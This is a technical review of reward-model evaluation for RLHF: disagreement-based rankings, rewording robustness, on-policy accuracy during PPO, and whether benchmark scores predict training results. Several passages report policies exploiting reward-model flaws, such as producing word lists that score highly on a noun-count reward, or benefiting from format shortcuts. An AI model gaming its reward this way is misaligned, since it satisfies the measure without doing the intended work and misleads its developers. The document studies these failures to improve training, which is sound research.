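The researchers took prompts from six public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them into new and more complex versions, to reduce the chance that the reward models had already seen the prompts. From this pool they drew 1,000 prompts and collected five responses to each from a group of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every response. Since their scales differ, the researchers rescaled each reward model's scores so that its lowest was 0 and its highest was 1.

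For reward models A and B, with rescaled scores s, the disagreement about responses y₁ and y₂ is

D = |[s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)] − [s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂)]|

If reward model A gives two responses scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and reward model B gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the gaps are 0.5 and −0.2, so D, the difference between the gaps, is 0.7. For each of the 45 matches between reward models, Luo and colleagues kept the ten response pairs with the largest D. Claude Sonnet 4 judged these 450 pairs without access to the reward models' scores. Judging every possible pair would have taken 10,000 comparisons. A reward model got a point when it ranked a pair the same way as the judge and the other reward model did not. Luo and colleagues then used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the points into a ranking.

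The ranking looks very different from the one on RewardBench 2. The table covers the seven reward models that are also among the top results in Malik and colleagues' paper.

| Reward model | Rank in the competition | Agreement with the judge | RewardBench 2 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9% | 73.9 |
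| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6% | 78.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9% | 84.1 |

The top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 came last, two places below a much smaller DeBERTa reward model that OpenAssistant released in 2023. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well some reward models generalise.

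Each agreement rate is relative to the other nine models and depends on only about 90 unusual pairs. When two reward models choose opposite responses, one must be right and the other wrong, so the rates would average about 50% if this happened on nearly all the selected pairs. The ten rates average 49.9%. An agreement rate of 24.9% therefore does not mean that the model is wrong about three-quarters of ordinary pairs.

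The rescaling may also distort the ranking. If a reward model gives a few extreme scores, rescaling squeezes the rest together and makes the gaps between them small. In a match with a model whose scores are more spread out, the largest values of D will mostly come from pairs that the opponent scores far apart. Models tend to be right more often on pairs they score far apart, so the squeezed model could lose many points even if it is just as accurate overall.

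Luo and colleagues checked the judge and the sampling. On 200 of the pairs, three language models agreed with each other at least 94.5% of the time, and each matched the majority view of three human researchers at least 92.5% of the time. The ranking changed little across five runs with different prompts and responses. These checks make it less likely that a biased judge or an unlucky sample explains the ranking, but all the runs used the same rescaling.

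The researchers also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 pairs selected in this way. They report that its average score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but the six domain scores they list average only 58.0%. Training on disagreements brought a small and uneven gain, with Ties rising by 7.1 points and Focus falling by 5.4.

### Harmless rewording

A reward model should make the same choice when a pair is reworded without changing its meaning. *reWordBench* applies 28 such changes to pairs from the original RewardBench. Some are mild, such as typos, paraphrases or extra spaces around punctuation. Others are designed to mislead the model. One adds the comment "# bad" to the end of every line of the correct code and "# good" to every line of the wrong code, which doesn't change what the programs do.

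In the mathematics pairs, every right answer appeared in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one came after the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original score had evidently come from recognising the format. The rewording also changed the ranking of the seven standard reward models. The one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes.

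The same team tried to fix the problem in training. For each training response y with human rating s, they added a paraphrase y′ and minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The second term, weighted by α = 10, penalises the reward model for scoring the two versions differently. On ordinary chat, rewording lowered a standard reward model's accuracy from 93.6% to 78.3%, and the new model's from 90.5% to 82.6%. The original benchmark would have ranked the less robust model higher. Although the team trained the new model only on paraphrases, the average drop in accuracy from the other changes also shrank, from 15.9 to 8.3 points. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later reused the benchmark to compare further training methods on Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 models.

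*Reward Auditor* measures a reward model's confidence as the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the labelled preference. This measure is finer than accuracy. If a typo lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.60, for example, accuracy doesn't change because both values are above 0.5.

To test whether such losses are due to chance, the method subtracts each pair's confidence after rewording from its confidence before. If the losses over 100 pairs average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, and the test statistic is t = 0.25 × √100 = 2.5.

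If the rewording had no systematic effect, gains and losses of the same size would be equally likely. The program therefore flips the sign of each pair's difference at random and calculates t again. It repeats this B times and counts how often, c, the random t is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

p = (c + 1)/(B + 1)

With 999 repeats and four such results, p is 0.005. *Reward Auditor* tested ten changes on each of 26 reward models. If no change mattered, these 260 tests would produce about 13 false alarms at the 5% level. The paper therefore includes a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

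Five changes altered the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five altered the responses, for example by using synonyms, Markdown formatting or translation. On chat questions, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models, and synonyms did so for 20. The web link, which affected more models than any other prompt change, did so for 13. All 22 affected models were vulnerable to at least one response change, and 15 were also vulnerable to a prompt change according to the paper's table, though the text gives the number as 21.

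These results fit LeVine and colleagues' finding that changed responses do more harm than changed prompts, and they cover many more reward models. They fit less well with the accuracy differences the same paper gives for InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter model. In the confidence test, that model's largest effects were 0.52 and 0.48, both for translated responses, while no prompt change had an effect above 0.27. The comparison is uneven, though, because translating a response alters far more text than adding a link to a prompt.

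For the 22 affected models, the effect size d for translation ranged from 0.14 to 0.74, where 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because d measures how consistent a loss is, an average loss of only 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.01 would also give 0.5, so a large effect may reverse few choices.

*Reward Auditor* found that reward models lost little confidence on mathematics and code, whereas *reWordBench* found large drops in accuracy on both. *Reward Auditor* used general rewording, which leaves a calculation intact, while *reWordBench* also targeted specific shortcuts such as the answer format. A reward model can be robust to rewording and still depend on these shortcuts.

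A small PPO experiment suggests that these weaknesses matter in training. *Reward Auditor* chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, and used each to train one policy on clean data and another on reworded prompts and restyled responses. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the second policy did against the first (a rank correlation of −0.88). However, choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation. The experiment also doesn't show which reward model produces the best policy, because it only compared policies trained with the same reward model.

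### How unfamiliar "unseen" prompts are

None of these tests measures how far its prompts and responses are from a reward model's training data. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with 20 common evaluations of language models and removed any overlap, but developers don't train reward models on those evaluations. An unreleased WildChat question can also closely resemble a published one, so even a new prompt may be of a very familiar kind.

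Outsiders often can't check whether test prompts and responses are unfamiliar to a reward model, because developers disclose different amounts about their training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) traces one Skywork reward model to a named dataset of 80,000 pairs, but describes InternLM2-7B's training data as more than 2.4 million pairs from people and AI systems. The base language model is also trained on a vast amount of text before reward training begins.

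A public test set also becomes more familiar over time. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 500 RewardBench 2 cases to develop its evaluation method and kept the other 1,263 cases outside the Ties subset for testing. This split is fair, but those 500 cases can no longer serve as unseen tests for anything built with that method.

Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same Tülu 3 model, one on Tülu's preference pairs and the other on Skywork's. The first scored 71.3% on Focus and 74.3% on factuality, while the second scored 93.7% and 62.9%. Both were tested on the same new prompts, so the choice of training data can change scores substantially. If a reward model's training data are undisclosed, a high score in one domain could mean that the model generalises well or that its data happened to cover that domain.

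## Accuracy on the responses of the model being trained

To check whether a reward model is still accurate late in PPO, researchers test it on the policy's own responses and repeat the test as training goes on. Fixed benchmarks can't show this because their responses come from other models. The two kinds of test can give different results. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), some reward models were accurate on UltraFeedback's ready-made responses but not on the policy's own. These reward models were ineffective for training and tended to produce policies that exploited their flaws, although training also depends on how much the scores vary.

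### How researchers measure it

Researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. For each checkpoint, they sample two responses to every prompt in a test set. A trusted source, which can be people, a gold reward model, a formula or an answer key, picks the better response. The researchers then count how often the frozen reward model scores that response higher.

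A gold reward model is also a trained network, so it can score unfamiliar responses incorrectly. If it shares some of the smaller reward model's errors, the measured accuracy will be too high.

The test needs many labels. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a five-point drop between two checkpoints could easily be chance. Such a drop reaches twice its standard error at about 670 pairs per checkpoint, or 6,700 labels for ten checkpoints. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) paid $60 for 500 labels from GPT-4. At that price the test would cost about $800, and human labels usually cost more, so most studies simulate them.

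### Why more of the same data may not help

A frozen reward model can be wrong about new responses even with unlimited training data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in its data, which usually come from the SFT model. A different approximation is generally best for a later policy's responses.

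Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers when both are under 300 words and the shorter when both are over 300, but a very simple reward model can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If all its training responses have 50 to 250 words, it learns "longer is better" and ranks every pair in that range correctly. Once PPO has pushed all the responses past 300 words, the reward model ranks every pair incorrectly. Training it on more responses of 50 to 250 words would not change what it learned.

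The argument proves only that, given unlimited data, a reward model fitted to the current responses would have a training loss at least as low as the frozen one's. The frozen model's accuracy need not fall, because the new responses could be easier to tell apart. But Ackermann and colleagues give a small two-dimensional example in which a reward model works well on samples from the starting policy and poorly on samples from the next one, and ordinary PPO stops improving early.

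### Frozen and refreshed reward models in D2PO

Singhal and colleagues measured on-policy accuracy in two setups. In the first, a frozen reward model labelled pairs of responses from the current policy, and the policy learned from those labels. In the second, their D2PO method, a gold source also labelled a few of the pairs at regular intervals, and the reward model continued training on those pairs.

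Four of their tasks had a gold reward that a program could calculate. One gave a point for each of 30 common words that appeared in a 50-word response, and another counted distinct nouns. A third rewarded text that was likely under a larger language model and unlikely under a smaller one. The last penalised mistakes in step-by-step arithmetic. The researchers also trained chat models, using GPT-4 or a strong reward model called Eurus as the gold source.

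The frozen reward model had learned from 50,000 pairs, but its accuracy on the policy's responses generally fell as training went on. The fall was clearest in the common-words and arithmetic tasks, and at some points accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. (The researchers left out pairs with equal gold rewards.)

The refreshed reward model had far less data, starting with 1,600 labelled pairs and receiving another 1,000 to 4,000 during training on the four tasks. Its accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes rose, while the original, frozen version often did worse on responses from the same run. In the chat experiment with Eurus, refreshing the reward model helped earlier in training, but by less than on the simpler tasks.

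A few new labels could affect accuracy. In a follow-up test, Singhal and colleagues took responses from the first sixteenth of training, trained the starting reward model on 5 or 50 newly labelled pairs, and tested it on 250 others from the same period.

| Task | No new labels | 5 new labels | 50 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 60% | 61% | 62% |
| Different nouns | 48% | 56.5% | 56% |
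| Likely for the larger model | 43% | 57% | 57% |

Implicit reward models, trained with DPO on the same data, barely changed. The table also shows that the starting reward models had poor accuracy on the policy's responses almost from the beginning. Part of the refreshed model's advantage may therefore come from having more labels, regardless of which policy produced the responses.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to PPO because the policy learned through DPO-type updates. The reward model only decided which response in a pair was better, so the size of the score gap had no effect on the update. PPO uses the scores themselves and may lead the policy to different kinds of text. The researchers also ran PPO with a frozen reward model trained on 50,000 pairs. PPO reached a lower gold reward than the DPO-type method on all four tasks (24.9 against 33.2 on the noun task), but they don't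 plot the reward model's accuracy during those runs.

The text was also unusual. One response in the noun task begins "Data Strips Construction Instrumentation Store Video Police Team Tools" and earns a gold reward of 40. A chat model that keeps writing sensible answers may stay much closer to its reward model's training data. The policies on these tasks were also small, with only 125 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The chat experiments are more realistic, but refreshing the reward model made less difference in them.

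### Supported and unsupported responses in PPO

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* measured accuracy in standard PPO runs without a KL penalty. The policy started as Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model served as the gold reward and labeled the 30,000 pairs used to train reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

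The researchers then used their next-token model of the reward model's training data to sort the policy's responses by how familiar the wording was. They called a response supported if every token had a probability above 1 in 10,000 given the text before it, and unsupported otherwise. The sorting depends on the reward model's training data, so a response can be unsupported even if the original policy could easily have written it.

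The test paired each response with the original policy's response to the same prompt and checked whether the reward model and the gold model preferred the same one. The three runs differed only in their random seed.

| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% | 17.8 points |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% | 9.3 points |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% | 15.8 points |

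The average gap was about 14 points. Accuracy on supported responses was close to the reward model's accuracy on an ordinary test set. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued.

These figures compare a response from the current policy with one from the original policy, whereas Singhal and colleagues measure accuracy on two responses from the current policy. Late in training, PPO may have raised the scores so much that the reward model scores the new response higher on nearly every prompt. Its accuracy is then roughly the share of prompts on which the gold model also scores the new response higher. An accuracy of 60% would mean that the reward model wrongly favors the new response on about 40% of prompts.

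Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the result can be even worse. It used a 7-billion-parameter reward model that was 82.9% accurate on held-out pairs, and GPT-4o replaced the human judges. The reward model's scores kept rising during PPO, but GPT-4o preferred the policy's responses to those of its starting version in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps and only 46.8% after 158. If the reward model had preferred the later policy's response every time, it would have disagreed with GPT-4o in more than half of the comparisons at step 158, despite its high accuracy on held-out pairs.

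The 14-point gap may partly reflect response length and stage of training, as well as unfamiliar wording. A single rare token makes a response unsupported, so longer responses are more likely to be unsupported. If each token had a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, about 10% of 100-token responses would be unsupported, compared with about 40% of 500-token ones. PPO's responses grew towards the maximum length, so the reward model may have had trouble with length as well as with unusual tokens. The averages also pool responses from the whole run, and unsupported responses were more common later, so the comparison is partly between early and late training.

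The paper's proposed training method provides stronger evidence that these responses matter. Besides the policy, PPO trains a value function, a network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Behaviour-supported regularisation trains this network to predict a very low value (−15 in the main experiments) after any unsupported token, and leaves its targets for other tokens unchanged. PPO then trains the policy to avoid unsupported tokens.

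With this change, the policy used few unsupported tokens throughout training, and the gold reward kept rising with all three sizes of reward model. Most of the alternatives overoptimised. A KL penalty prevented overoptimisation only while the policy stayed fairly close to its starting point, whereas the change worked at larger distances. In the experiment with GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained with the change beat its starting version in 61.5% of comparisons after 158 steps.

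This supports the idea that unsupported responses cause overoptimisation, but the method also produced shorter responses than standard PPO, so the result doesn't separate the effects of wording and length. The researchers also note that the reward model may be unable to judge any response to an unfamiliar prompt reliably, and avoiding unusual tokens would not fix that.

### Answers that an answer key can check

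A program can label every response to a mathematics problem by comparing it with the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, labelled all 25,600 answers in each training run this way. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

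Their reward came from a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter language model, with an extra output layer that gives the probability that the final answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze it. The comparison judge used the same language model and calibration data, but took the probability directly from the model's next-token predictions.

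On the policy's own answers, the new judge had a calibration error of 0.074, versus 0.141 for the other judge. The average reward it gave stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, while the other judge's was 9 to 13 points below. The new judge's average reward did not rise relative to true accuracy, as it should have if the policy had learned to fool it. The policy's accuracy on a separate set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as in a run that used the answer key as the reward (76.9%).

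These are errors in the judge's probability that a single answer is correct, so they can't be compared with LeVine and colleagues' 14.5% for choices between two summaries. Agnihotri and Kapoor also ran each experiment with only one seed, and they work for the company that built the judge.

The judge's good calibration depended on the mix of problems. When the researchers trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were, and the calibration error rose to 0.11. The judge could still separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its earlier calibration did not fit a set in which most answers were wrong.

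*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports similar stability on reasoning tasks, using a frozen critic (a value function) as the reward. Three runs stayed stable for 310 to 378 steps, with average response length within 13% of its starting value. But a version that used the critic's raw score shortened responses by 73% within 100 steps, so even on these tasks only some forms of frozen reward are safe.

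There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to open-ended preferences. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem stays wrong however confident or well formatted it is, and a capable judge can often work out the solution. A judge of advice or creative writing has no such independent check. People may prefer a confident tone only up to a point, or disagree about it, so the original preference labels can become a poor guide as the policy's style changes.

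Judging correctness also takes different skills from judging preference. On answers labelled right or wrong, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was 73.5% accurate, compared with 66.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the Skywork model scored higher, at 95.1% to the judge's 89.1%.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) shows how a frozen reward can go wrong in chat, where there is no answer key. The researchers built the reward from eight features, including length, that distinguished example answers from the policy's responses. With the reward frozen, average response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The resulting policy scored 58.1% in comparisons with an instruction-tuned model, while a policy whose reward they kept updating scored 85.8%. But the reward was much simpler than a typical reward model and was learned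 from examples of good answers, without preference pairs.

### Easy pairs and close pairs

On-policy accuracy can also fall even if the reward model is as good as before. PPO trains the policy to produce a narrower range of high-scoring responses, so two samples from a later policy may be closer in quality and harder to rank.

Suppose a reward model's estimate of the difference in quality between two responses has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true difference is 1.28, it picks the better response 90% of the time. If the difference is 0.25, it does so only 60% of the time. At the start of training, half the pairs are easy and half are close, so its accuracy is

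0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

Later, only a tenth of the pairs are easy:

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60% = 63%

Accuracy has dropped by 12 points, but the reward model's errors are the same size as before. The average loss in quality per choice has fallen from 0.114 to 0.103, because a wrong choice lowers quality by 1.28 on an easy pair and only 0.25 on a close one.

Human labels make the problem worse because people are less consistent on close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a perfect reward model agrees with a single annotator 69% of the time when the score gap is 0.8, but only 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2. Even a perfect model's accuracy could therefore fall during training.

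One solution is to group the pairs at each checkpoint by the difference in their gold rewards, calculate accuracy within each group, and average the groups using the same weights at every checkpoint. In the example, giving each group a weight of one half yields 75% at both checkpoints. A real loss of skill would lower accuracy within the groups. None of the three main studies does this, though two control for part of the problem.

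Singhal and colleagues leave out exact ties but keep near-ties, so closer pairs may explain some of the frozen reward model's decline. Closer pairs can't easily explain why the refreshed reward model did better on responses from the same run, because both models were tested on the same pairs. The refreshed model's success also shows that at least some of those pairs were not too close to rank.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* does not control for how close the two responses in each pair are in gold score. The pairs may become easier during training, because the policy moves further from the original responses it is compared with, and this would hide some of the reward model's loss of skill. Without the gold score differences for supported and unsupported pairs, we cannot tell whether the 14-point gap is too large or too small.

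Agnihotri and Kapoor come closest to controlling for difficulty. They group the problems by how many of the policy's eight answers were correct, and in every group their judge ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than the comparison judge did. When only one answer was correct, their judge gave it the highest score 59.3% of the time, against 52.3% for the comparison judge and 12.5% for guessing. But these figures combine answers from all 100 steps, so they don't show whether either judge became worse at ranking answers as the policy changed.

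## Whether reward-model accuracy predicts the outcome of training

Training a policy on every available reward model costs far too much, so developers usually choose one by its benchmark score. Researchers can test how well this works by training many policies that differ only in the reward model used. In these studies, benchmark scores are good predictors of how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses, but much weaker predictors of the results of PPO.

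### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The language model doesn't change. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method, because only the order of the scores matters.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in this way. Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the results of the responses they picked.

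The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak language model. Stronger ones got more of their 16 answers right, which left fewer wrong answers for the reward models to rule out, and results on different tests no longer correlated with each other. The figure of 0.87 may therefore not hold for a model that answers most questions correctly.

Best-of-N also limits how far the distribution of responses can shift, because it can make a response at most N times as likely. If N is 16, a response that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts can be the final answer at most once in 625. PPO has no such limit and can make a rare response the usual one.

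### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO, with the KL penalty β set to 0.05. They measured each policy's average score on nine standard tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
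| Built on Tülu, Tülu data included | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tülu, labels deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, only Skywork data | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models. Across all 17, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO results is about 0.7, but it falls to about 0.2 without the one reward model that scored 6.1.

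Small differences in policy scores within the first row probably mean little. Two of its reward models had the same base model, training data and listed settings, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. That 0.8-point gap is two-thirds of the 1.2-point range for the whole group.

Malik and colleagues tried several PPO settings for each reward model and reported the best checkpoint, which may also have hidden differences between the models. Choosing the best checkpoint is reasonable for a developer who can test them all, but it makes a run that peaked early and then collapsed look as good as one that stayed at its peak. The experiment therefore can't show whether a higher-scoring reward model makes PPO more stable.

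### Mismatched base models and training data

The policies in the first row averaged 60.1. Those trained with Llama-based reward models averaged 55.6, only 1.5 points above the starting model. They gained about a quarter as much from PPO, even though their reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17. Lowering β to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

The reward models' training data can't explain the whole difference. One Llama-based reward model was trained only on the Tülu preference data, as were six of the nine in the first row. The policy trained with it scored 56.4, at least three points below the policies trained with those six. The two base models, Tülu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training.

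Malik and colleagues don't establish why the mismatch makes the PPO results so much worse. In a separate test with 977 prompts, they found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model's family. A Llama-based reward model might therefore reward a Tülu policy for imitating Llama's style, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

The two reward models trained only on Skywork data led to an average of 57.8, which is 2.3 points below the first row. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in prompts, because PPO used prompts from the Tülu data. But the Tülu data also includes some responses from Tülu SFT itself and has 270,000 pairs, compared with Skywork's 80,000, so the drop could also come from unfamiliar responses or less data.

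The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at best-of-16 selection, so they could rank the starting policy's responses well. But they may have become less accurate as PPO changed those responses, or they may have scored the responses so similarly that the policy learned slowly, and best-of-N would not reveal either problem.

Using another benchmark would not have helped much. Across the 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that its developers had checked against actual training results.

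### Preference Proxy Evaluations and human votes

To build that benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024) trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. They put these versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Over six days in September 2024, they collected 12,190 votes on the nine versions and three unmodified Llama models.

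The reported correlation between the benchmark and people's preferences was 0.77. Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor. The original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, but Frick and colleagues had picked mostly high-scoring reward models, which makes any benchmark look less predictive.

The training algorithm was DPO, not PPO. The base model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. Each training pair used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and a response of random rank as the rejected one. Because all the responses came from the base model, the reward models never scored responses from a policy that their own scores had changed. This is closer to best-of-16 selection than to PPO, and Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

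Nine reward models is also a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, even before allowing for the many measures the researchers compared. The two best policies were trained with Athene reward models, which several of the same researchers had helped to build. In the published figures, the correlation between overall accuracy and Arena score is 0.71 across all nine reward models, but only 0.28 without the two Athene models.

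The differences between policies were also modest. Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, which means people would prefer the best policy to the worst in about 56% of comparisons. The unmodified model scored 1178, and four of the nine trained policies scored slightly lower.

The paper also found, perhaps more usefully for PPO, that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Two reward models with the same average could then give quite different results if one is adequate everywhere and the other is excellent at code but poor at mathematics.

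Malik and colleagues' PPO runs directly test whether the benchmark predicts the outcome of PPO. The three Llama-based reward models were 63.2% to 63.5% accurate on the benchmark's human preference pairs, matching the best of the nine Tülu-based models in the first row, but the policies trained with them were still several points worse.

### The Accuracy Paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Moderately accurate reward models gave the best results for every quality and policy size.

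These experiments used PPO, but on a small scale. The largest policy had about 770 million parameters, and the training set had 3,853 questions. The reward models were built on Longformer, a network designed to process long texts. Chen and colleagues varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps, so the less accurate ones had also trained for less time.

For factuality, accuracy ranged from 64% after two training steps to 77% after 1,256. A network learns almost nothing in two steps, so the model probably scored 64% because about 64% of the labels were the same. The useful range of accuracy may therefore have been narrower than it looks.

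Other reward models, rather than people, rated the finished policies' answers, and these judges were no more accurate than the best reward models used in training. The relevance judge was right 69.6% of the time. If it were equally accurate on relevant and irrelevant answers, a real increase of 10 percentage points in the share of relevant answers would be measured as about 4 points. The judges could also have favoured policies that shared their mistakes.

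Choosing the best result from many combinations makes the pattern more likely to appear by chance. If ten reward models were equally good for training and luck alone decided which policy scored highest, the policy trained with the most accurate one would come first only one time in ten. Only repeated runs could show whether the advantage of moderate accuracy is real.

Chen and colleagues suggest that overly accurate reward models cause overfitting. But a reward model that had memorised its training examples should do worse on a test set, and the more accurate models did better. A more plausible explanation is that longer training made them better at scoring the dataset's answers but worse at scoring the policy's own.

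The spread of the scores is another possible cause. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the best one gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. For relevance, its rewards were also higher. The KL divergence was lower with the best reward model for relevance, but higher for the other two qualities. Chen and colleagues also stopped training when the KL divergence passed a limit, so some runs may have had less time to improve.

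More recent results suggest the opposite. *CleanRM* (2026) compares ordinary reward models with ones whose training corrects for noisy preference labels. After GRPO, every correction method led to safer policies than ordinary reward-model training did, with both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-8B, one existing method raised the safety score on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, from 0.665 to 0.727, and CleanRM's own method raised it further. These results are a good reason not to make a reward model less accurate on purpose, although they don't rule out a paradox in Chen and colleagues' setup.

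### Accurate scores that are too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives a mathematical reason why accuracy alone doesn't ensure effective training. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses that a policy is likely to write, the training objective is almost flat, so the policy learns slowly.

The relevant measure is the variance of the scores for one prompt. For responses y drawn from policy π,

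Var = average of [r(x, y) − average score]²

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give responses A, B and C, and people prefer A to B and B to C. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which ranks all three pairs correctly but gives a variance of only about 0.00007. Another scores them 1.0, 0.0 and 0.1. It wrongly ranks C above B, so it gets two of the three pairs right, but the variance of its scores is about 0.20.

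In a simple policy that has one adjustable number for each response, the push on that number is

π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − average score]

For response A, this is 0.0033 with the accurate reward model and 0.211 with the less accurate one. After one update at a learning rate of 1, the accurate reward model raises A's probability from 33.3% to 33.4%, while the less accurate one raises it to 40.7%. The less accurate reward model does better here because it correctly scores A far above the other two responses, and its mistake concerns those two, which the policy should abandon anyway.

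The paper's first theorem puts a lower limit on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether measured by the true reward or the reward model's score. Other things being equal, this limit is proportional to Var^(−1/3), so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times longer. A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This theorem assumes a very simple policy and exact calculation of each update, and it doesn't establish how often this happens.

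The researchers tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of responses from the starting policy and UltraFeedback, and made a sixth by compressing the gold scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The table shows three of the five, the compressed version and the gold reward.

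| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

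Training on the squeezed version raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the proxy reward models worked better than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward of policies trained on proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

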